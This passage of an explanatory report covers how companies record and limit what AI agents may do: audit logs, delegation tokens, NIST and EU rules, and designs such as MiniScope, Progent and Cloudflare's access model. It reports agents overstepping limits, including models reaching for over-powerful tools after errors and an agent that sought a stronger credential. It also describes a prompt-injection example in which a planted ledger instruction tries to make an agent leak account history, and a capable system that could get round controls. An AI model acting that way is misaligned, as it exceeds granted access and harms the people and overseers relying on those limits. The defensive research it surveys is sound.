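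Tracing a refund takes more steps when agents call other agents. Suppose the shop gives refunds to a separate billing agent, which takes requests from the support agent. The payment provider sees only the billing agent. To get back to the customer's message, the accountant has to match the logs of both agents, by time if they share no reference number. She also has to find both the decision that let the billing agent issue refunds and the decision that let the support agent give it instructions. Different people made these decisions, perhaps without either knowing about the other.

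Establishing who allowed what is even harder if the calling agent belongs to someone else. Stojan cites Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, which found that 97.7% of the AI agent sessions it considered legitimate had no verified statement of what the agent was or whom it represented.

Coding agents often keep their permissions in settings files. If a Claude Code allow-rule is in a file that the team shares through version control, anyone on the team can see who added it and when. If it is in a developer's personal file, an edit overwrites the old rule, and the only copy may be lost when she gets a new laptop. Someone else may also have written the file. Stojan also describes a warning from the security company Check Point about attackers who plant a configuration file, which the agent then trusts in every later session.

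Changing defaults can make it hard to tell which mode a run started in, even when every file survives. Anthropic changed the starting mode for some scripted Claude Code runs in late September and changed it back in mid-October, so the same unedited script could have started in auto mode on 6 October and in Manual on 20 October. An auditor would need to know which version the machine was running that day and which provider it used, and then check Anthropic's release notes. A company can make this much easier by logging the version number with each run.

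### What the model's maker can see

Anthropic can't reliably fill these gaps either, even though it receives the requests customers send to its API. In its February study, it said it had "no reliable way" to group separate API requests into sessions, and only limited visibility into the systems its customers build. For example, it couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered ever took place.

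For the £45 refund, Anthropic would receive the model's tool call and the list of tools the shop offered the model. It wouldn't receive the Stripe key, so it couldn't check what the key allows. The shop's approval rule is in Stripe, where Anthropic can't see it either. So even the company that makes the model can't audit what customers have connected it to.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. That helps with the action log, but a session doesn't show who set up the developer's accounts or why.

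Most customers probably wouldn't want Anthropic to know more. If it held a full list of its customers' keys, staff and approval rules, it would be an obvious target for thieves. Anthropic wants researchers to develop privacy-protecting ways to link requests, but from these it would learn more about what agents do, not who authorised them. A regulator that wanted to know how many agents can move money would have to ask the companies that run them.

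### The October 2026 survey

In October, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said their organisations had handed AI some decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, according to Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that the respondents came from ten markets and that Illumio published the research. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can reach one another, so it benefits if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

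In the 70% figure, a company that stopped approving routine reports counts the same as one that stopped approving payments. The two figures also don't show how many companies have both problems. If 70% have dropped some approvals and 51% can't audit every action, between 21% and 51% have both.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could audit every action. Another vendor, Salt Security, found that only 12.5% fully tracked their agents' actions, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). The true share of companies with a complete action log could therefore be well below half.

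A company with a complete action log would count among Illumio's 49% even if nobody there knew who had given the agent its key. Some of Illumio's other results are more relevant to how access is granted. In the past year, 26% of respondents had found an AI agent or tool connected to systems without security approval. The same share would be comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions unsupervised. If one agent gave another access, an auditor tracing that decision would find the first agent's name, and would then have to find out who had let it grant access.

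Respondents also had to pick their two main controls for AI. Only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least popular answer. Such a definition would give auditors part of the record they need, because it lists the permitted actions, has an author and usually has a date. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

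### Does it help to name someone in advance?

If a company can't reconstruct who allowed something, it can at least decide beforehand who will answer for it. Nandakumara thinks that person should be the business leader who approved the agent's use. He says financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

Elsewhere, there is little agreement on who that person is. In *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) by ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors, 28% of respondents said the board or executives would be responsible, 18% said the head of information or technology, and 13% said the head of information security. Another 20% didn't know who would be responsible, and 20% didn't know how people at their organisation oversaw AI's decisions.

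Naming a responsible person gives a regulator someone to question and gives that person a strong reason to keep records. But the shop's owner could accept full responsibility for the £45 refund without knowing how the agent became able to issue it.

### Separate identities and delegation tokens

The simplest technical remedy is to give each agent its own account, so that its actions appear in the log under its own name and not a staff member's. The Cloud Security Alliance's note recommends tying each identity to a named owner and a business purpose. Suppliers are building products for this. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform with controls on agents' identity, authority and access. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes similar work by groups including the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards.

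Adoption of digital IDs for AI agents is at an early stage, even in government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

A separate account shows when it was created and perhaps who owns the agent. But the owner may not have granted the access, because she may have taken over the agent from a colleague who left.

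A delegation token goes further by naming both the person and the agent. OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP builds on, has had an extension for this since 2020. In a company that used it, a refund could work like this:

1. Priya, a support worker, logs in and asks the support agent to refund a customer.
2. The company's identity server issues a token. It names Priya as the person whose authority the agent is using and the support agent as the one acting, and it can include a list of permitted actions and an expiry time.
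3. The agent sends the token with its request, and the payment system logs both names.
4. If the support agent passes the job to the billing agent, the server can issue a new token that names the billing agent as the current actor and lists the support agent behind it.

This would repair several of the breaks, as long as every system along the way reads and keeps the names. Under the extension, receiving systems are to ignore earlier agents in the chain when deciding whether to allow a request, so those agents' names serve only as a record.

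The token shows that the agent was using Priya's authority at 14:12, but not whether she wanted this refund, who decided that the agent could act for support staff, or what that person knew. When an agent works through a queue overnight, there may be no individual user to name. A thief with a stolen token could also appear in the log as Priya and her agent, which is one reason NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published final guidance in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

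### Lists of agents

An inventory lists a company's agents and, ideally, what each one can reach. According to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), 21.1% of organisations can't account for unsanctioned agent activity. The share that can't tell whether employees are using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. The software company AvePoint paid for the report.

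Of these remedies, an inventory could most easily record the decision itself. It would need a few more columns, for who approved the access, when, after what assessment and until what date. It would also have to keep old entries, because the accountant checking in December needs to know what was true in October.

Jai Dargan, whose company Hydden sells identity software, points out to Stojan that an agent which exists for a minute will never appear in a quarterly review. He recommends logging each change of access as it happens, in a record that nobody can edit and the agent can't reach. This would solve the problem of overwritten settings, but somebody would still have to record the reason for each change.

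### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), asks the public open questions, including how to tie an agent's actions "back to human authorization" in a way that nobody can later deny, and how to apply least privilege when people can't fully predict what an agent will need to do.

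Comments closed in April. NIST then began a series of blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation. By late October, the series had moved on to design principles for identity systems, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide containing worked examples that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

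The project would link each action to an agent and each agent to a user, which would make action logs much more useful. It starts with agents inside companies and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't yet help with most of the visitors Arkose counted. None of the draft's five areas of interest covers recording why someone granted the access.

### The EU's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. Suppliers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these requirements don't apply yet, and they almost certainly won't cover the shop's refund agent.

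These are action logs, and the Act requires them to name people in one case. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, they must identify the people who checked the result. The six-month minimum may also be too short for tracing a grant of access. If a company widened a system's access in May and the system made a serious mistake in December, the company could already have lawfully deleted the May logs.

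Another duty in the Act comes closer to requiring a grant record. Public bodies must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before first using them, and send the results to a regulator. The same applies to lenders that use AI to judge whether people can get credit. The assessment has to describe how the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it, but it doesn't have to say which account the system logs in with.

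## Could the actuation boundary be made a working control point?

A complete log would show the shop's accountant how the £45 refund happened, but it wouldn't have stopped the refund. A check at the actuation boundary, where the model's tool call becomes an action in Stripe, might have. A control point is a place where someone can stop an action, limit it or attach conditions to it. For the boundary to work as one, it has to meet four requirements:

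- **Every action passes through it.** A refund check in the agent software achieves little if the agent can also find the Stripe key and contact Stripe from the command line.
- **The agent can't alter it.** If the agent can edit the file that holds its rules, the rules are only advice.
- **Somebody sets its rules knowingly.** Otherwise it will reliably enforce whatever settings happened to be there.
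- **It can refuse one action without stopping all the work.** If every refusal halts the agent, staff will soon switch the check off.

Popular kits for building agents don't meet the first requirement by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but they don't authorise each call based on its particular values. A developer who adds a refund tool has in effect authorised every refund it can make, except any that Stripe's rules block.

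Checking each call needn't slow an agent down much. In Fatmi's prototype, half of all decisions took under 2.3 milliseconds and 95% took under 10. The receiving tool acts only on a signed permit tied to one exact action, so a permit for a £25 refund can't be used for a £2,500 one. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. But Fatmi reports that the check covered 99.93% of attempts in normal running, and by the paper's definition the rest ran without a valid permit. At a million actions a day, that rate would let through 700. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults that the test introduced on purpose.

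### Credentials that expire with the task

Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering everything its role might need. People granted excessive access long before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

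The alternative is to issue a credential for one task and let it expire. When a customer reports a cracked lamp, the shop's identity server would issue a token that covers refunds on that order for ten minutes. If an agent found the token in a file a month later, as the PocketOS agent found Crane's, it couldn't use it. Noyan argues for this approach because no agent can misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons.

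Expiry keeps an agent from holding access indefinitely, which checking each action doesn't do. *CreepScope* (2026) treats the two as different properties. A system could correctly approve every call on Monday and still leave the agent with the same access on Friday.

A short-lived token can still permit too much. Most services use OAuth scopes, which cover a type of operation, such as starting a transfer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the server then can't distinguish the transfer the user wanted from any other transfer the scope allows. The paper proposes authorising the specific operation that the user's request implies. In its tests, this allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack. But requests can be vague, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a manipulated request could produce a broader authorisation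 than the user intended.

### MiniScope: permissions worked out from the task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail or Slack and calculates how little access a task needs:

1. MiniScope uses each service's public documentation to list which functions each permission allows. If one permission allows everything another does and more, it counts as broader.
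2. The user makes a request, and the agent submits a plan of the functions it will call.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of permissions that covers the plan.
4. If the agent lacks any of them, the user can allow them always, for this session or once, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the permissions and only then attaches the user's real credentials, which the agent never sees.

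The third step is a small optimisation problem. A solver selects a set of permissions that covers every planned call. It counts the functions each selected permission allows and minimises the sum of those counts.

Choosing the permission that allows the fewest functions can give odd results. Suppose an agent needs to read an event, and two permissions would let it. One allows two functions, reading and deleting events, and the other allows three kinds of reading. The solver would choose the one that allows deletion. Developers can substitute a better measure, but then somebody has to decide how many kinds of reading are as bad as one kind of deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that the problem is general, because a task can have two minimal permissions, neither of which contains the other. "Least privilege" then has no single answer until someone judges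 which access matters more.

MiniScope increased task time by 1–6%. For tasks across several apps, the average rose from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the permissions. These times exclude the wait for a person to answer prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something in 18–60% of requests, depending on their habits. That is several times fewer prompts than asking about each function separately, but still a lot, given how people treat prompts. Language models wrote all the requests, so real use may differ.

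Zhu and colleagues also ran their solver on the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025, and found six whose permissions went beyond what their listed features needed. The listed features of ChatGPT's Gmail connector covered only reading emails, but its permissions also allowed changing and deleting them. Even a user who read the feature list carefully would have granted more access than she knew.

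### Progent: rules checked before each tool call

MiniScope can allow an agent to send Slack messages, but it doesn't restrict who receives them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check the details of each call as well. For the shop, a rule might allow `create_refund` only for order 8841 and only up to 2500 pence. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and drafts rules for the task.
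2. Ordinary software compares each tool call with the rules. It applies prohibitions first and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent the reason and tells it to try another way, so the work continues.
4. As the agent learns more, the language model may propose new rules. A solver checks whether they would allow any call that the old rules didn't.

New rules take effect automatically only if every call they allow is already allowed by the current rules. Any other change needs approval. Even if the language model makes a mistake or is manipulated, it therefore can't give the agent more access without approval.

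Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on one standard set of tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. On the first set of tests, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion.

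These results are impressive, but all five accidents described earlier happened without an attacker. Rules work best on tools with a few clear inputs, such as one that issues refunds, and are much weaker on tools that run Python commands. Progent's simplest installation, a proxy between the agent and its tools, doesn't cover tools built into the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a review of security methods, notes that the guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and that people often make mistakes when they write them by hand.

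### The Agent Access Model: enforcement in two places

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposes enforcing limits both in the agent software and on the network. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, illustrates the design with an agent that compares a company's accounts every night:

1. A person writes a template for this type of task. The agent may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
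2. Each night, the system works out what the template, the authority of whoever started the task and the data owners' rules all allow. It issues a credential for that access which lasts ten minutes.
3. The agent fetches the report, which the company has marked as protected. Before the model sees it, the system closes the routes to the processor and its support desk.
4. One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to, and the agent software refuses. If it tried to connect directly, the network would refuse too.
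5. The agent posts its summary through a form that accepts only a status and totals, which leaves no room for the account history.

Access can only shrink during a task. If the agent needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

Silverlock gives no measurements, and a customer would need the sort of network controls that Cloudflare sells. But the design does more than the others to help people set rules knowingly. Suppose the shop has 12 types of task and its agent runs 5,000 of them a month. The owner can't consider 5,000 approvals carefully, but she could read 12 templates with care, sign each one and note her reasons. The signed templates would serve as grant records.

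The design doesn't yet work for agents that several people share. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has read them for Alice might reveal them to Bob. Silverlock says nobody can reliably prevent this end to end today. The company can run the agent separately for each person or limit it to what everyone may see, but either option makes it less useful. The shop's operations manager would have the same problem with her 12 support staff.

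### Do models restrain themselves?

Loose permissions would matter less if models reliably chose the weakest tool that would do the job. In June 2026, Yang, Bu and colleagues tested eleven models on this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with six tools that could complete it. Three were ordinary tools and three had more power than needed, such as a tool that writes directly to a company's staff database without the usual checks. The first call to an ordinary tool returned a temporary error. A model failed if it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

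Six of the eleven models failed in more than 30% of tasks. The worst, the small open model Qwen3-8B, failed in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool errors caused many of the failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five of its 53 failures. In 13 it switched to one after one ordinary tool had returned an error, and in 35 after two had. The PocketOS agent also looked for a stronger credential after a login didn't work.

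General safety training didn't fix overreach. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both learned to refuse, but one then overreached only slightly less often (62.5% of tasks, down from 68.8%) and the other more often (60.7%, up from 50.4%). Training aimed at overreach worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

*FORTIS*, a benchmark by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), produced worse results. It gave ten models requests about email, shopping and files. In one test, each model picked a "skill", a written guide that covers a type of task and sets limits on it. The models failed 35.5–52.7% of the time, mostly by picking a skill with more power than the request needed. In the other test, they received the right skill, including its written limits, and chose tools from the full list. They failed 45.2–66.6% of the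 time, rising to 75.0–97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient.

Those last figures probably overstate the danger. The tool test counted a model as over-privileged if it chose any tool outside the reference answer, even if that tool was no more powerful. The overall failure rate also includes empty or unreadable answers, which made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures. The designers didn't tell the models how powerful each tool was, and they deliberately made the broad tools easier to use. Still, the models were given the skill's limits and often did not follow them. Li and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to enforce such limits.

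Would it help to tell a model how powerful its tools are? Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks in October on eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", or an instruction to use the least powerful tool and retry before moving up, or both. The open model Qwen3.5-397B showed the largest gain in tasks finished safely:

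| Help the model got | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the failure rate as Yang and colleagues define it, but mostly by delaying the model's use of a powerful tool. The model turned to one after all three ordinary tools had returned errors, although any of them would have worked on a second attempt. Adding the instruction reduced failures much more. Labels showing each tool's response time didn't reduce failures on any model, so the effect of the original labels came from the information about power.

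Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of tasks, but it finished only 19.9% of them because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A bank would want this behavior, but a developer who left an agent running overnight might respond by giving it more access.

The exact rates don't transfer to real agents. Both sets of tests used simulated tools with scripted errors, and the labels in the October study separated ordinary from powerful tools perfectly, which real labels wouldn't. The rates also depend on the set-up, since Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9% of the time in June and 12.9% in October on the same tasks. All the models are also older than the best ones available in December 2026. But the results show that restraint varies widely between models and weakens when something goes wrong, so a company shouldn't rely on it as its only limit.

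### What narrow access costs

Narrow limits will sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose the shop's rules wrongly stop 2% of its 200 daily refunds, and each takes staff five minutes to sort out. Staff would spend 20 minutes a day on these, compared with 400 minutes if they checked every refund by hand at two minutes each. The 2% is invented, and whether the rules are worthwhile depends on the real figure. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the field has no agreed way to judge these systems, and recommends that researchers report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

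People also have to write the rules, and Silverlock admits that those in charge of them may grant too many permissions to avoid support tickets. He suggests using records of past runs to propose changes, such as removing a permission that many successful runs never used. A person should still review each proposal, because an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency.

No one can write rules for every task in advance, either. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. Progent would require approval to widen the rules, while Cloudflare's model would require a new task unless the template already allowed the extra steps. In Progent's tests, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. That is encouraging because people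 pay more attention to requests when there are fewer of them, but work that often changes direction would produce more.

### When harmless permissions combine

Reading customer records and sending email are normal parts of support work, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger. The same leak can happen when the permissions belong to different agents, if one saves a summary of the records in a folder that another uses for its mailings. A check that looks at each call separately could approve every step.

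*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how permissions combine across a company's agents before the agents run, so that people can redesign risky combinations or require approval for them. Noyan would prohibit particular combinations outright. Cloudflare's model handles the most obvious case by blocking an agent's outbound routes once it has read protected data.

All three depend on someone recognising that a combination is dangerous. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs, which a team could review in a few days, but they also make 1,140 groups of three. Software can list them, but someone still has to decide which are dangerous. Giving the agent five permissions is easier, because they make only ten pairs.

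### What if the system is very capable?

A control point is software that people write and configure, so it will have flaws. A very capable system might find one, persuade whoever approves exceptions, or do harm through a series of permitted actions. Progent's proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the rules can't widen without approval, not that everything they allow is safe.

Narrow access still helps because it gives such a system less to work with, and separate barriers may force it to find more than one flaw. But these barriers become less reliable as systems get better than their builders at finding flaws, and the tests above don't measure how well they would hold against a system like that. It would be reasonable to use the barriers for today's agents, but they wouldn't prove that a much more capable agent is safe.

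### Who should hold the control point?

Five parties could set limits at the boundary. Each lacks some of the information it would need, and each has some reason to be lenient:

| Who | What they can see | What they would gain by loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they meant by the request, but rarely everything the credential allows | Fewer interruptions |
| Employer | The agent's purpose and, if it keeps good records, its accounts | Lower costs, and less risk of losing business to a less careful rival |
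| Maker of the agent software | Tool calls, if the program reports them, but not the limits set in other systems | Agents that finish more work, and so more customers |
| Owner of the receiving system | Every request it receives and what the credential allows, but not why the agent sent it | More business and fewer support tickets |
| Regulator | What companies report and inspectors find | Less opposition from industry |

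The owner of the receiving system is best placed to set hard limits, because a request has to reach that system however the agent found the key. Zhu and colleagues also think service providers are best placed to define how permissions relate to each other. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now protects customers who have never thought about agents. Stripe can cap a refund, but it can't judge whether the customer deserves it, because it can't tell whether a lamp arrived cracked.

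The employer can decide what the agent is for, and therefore which types of task it needs to do. The user knows whether a particular refund was intended, but is also the most likely to want to skip the prompt. The software maker can improve or loosen the limits for all its customers with a single update.

A regulator can't assess individual refunds, and formal sign-off works best for a specific product or use. The regulator could instead require payment and hosting companies to offer narrow credentials that expire and to delay irreversible deletions. Inspectors could check for both without knowing which model a customer uses.

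Several parties can share control. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each add rules, and the developer and user can tighten the limits set above them but not loosen them. Cloudflare's model similarly allows only what every party has agreed to. If the user becomes careless, the organisation's limits still apply.

But wrongful refusals add up across layers. If four layers each independently block 1% of legitimate actions, together they block about 4%. An employee whose work is blocked may not know which layer is responsible, and will probably loosen whichever one she can change herself.
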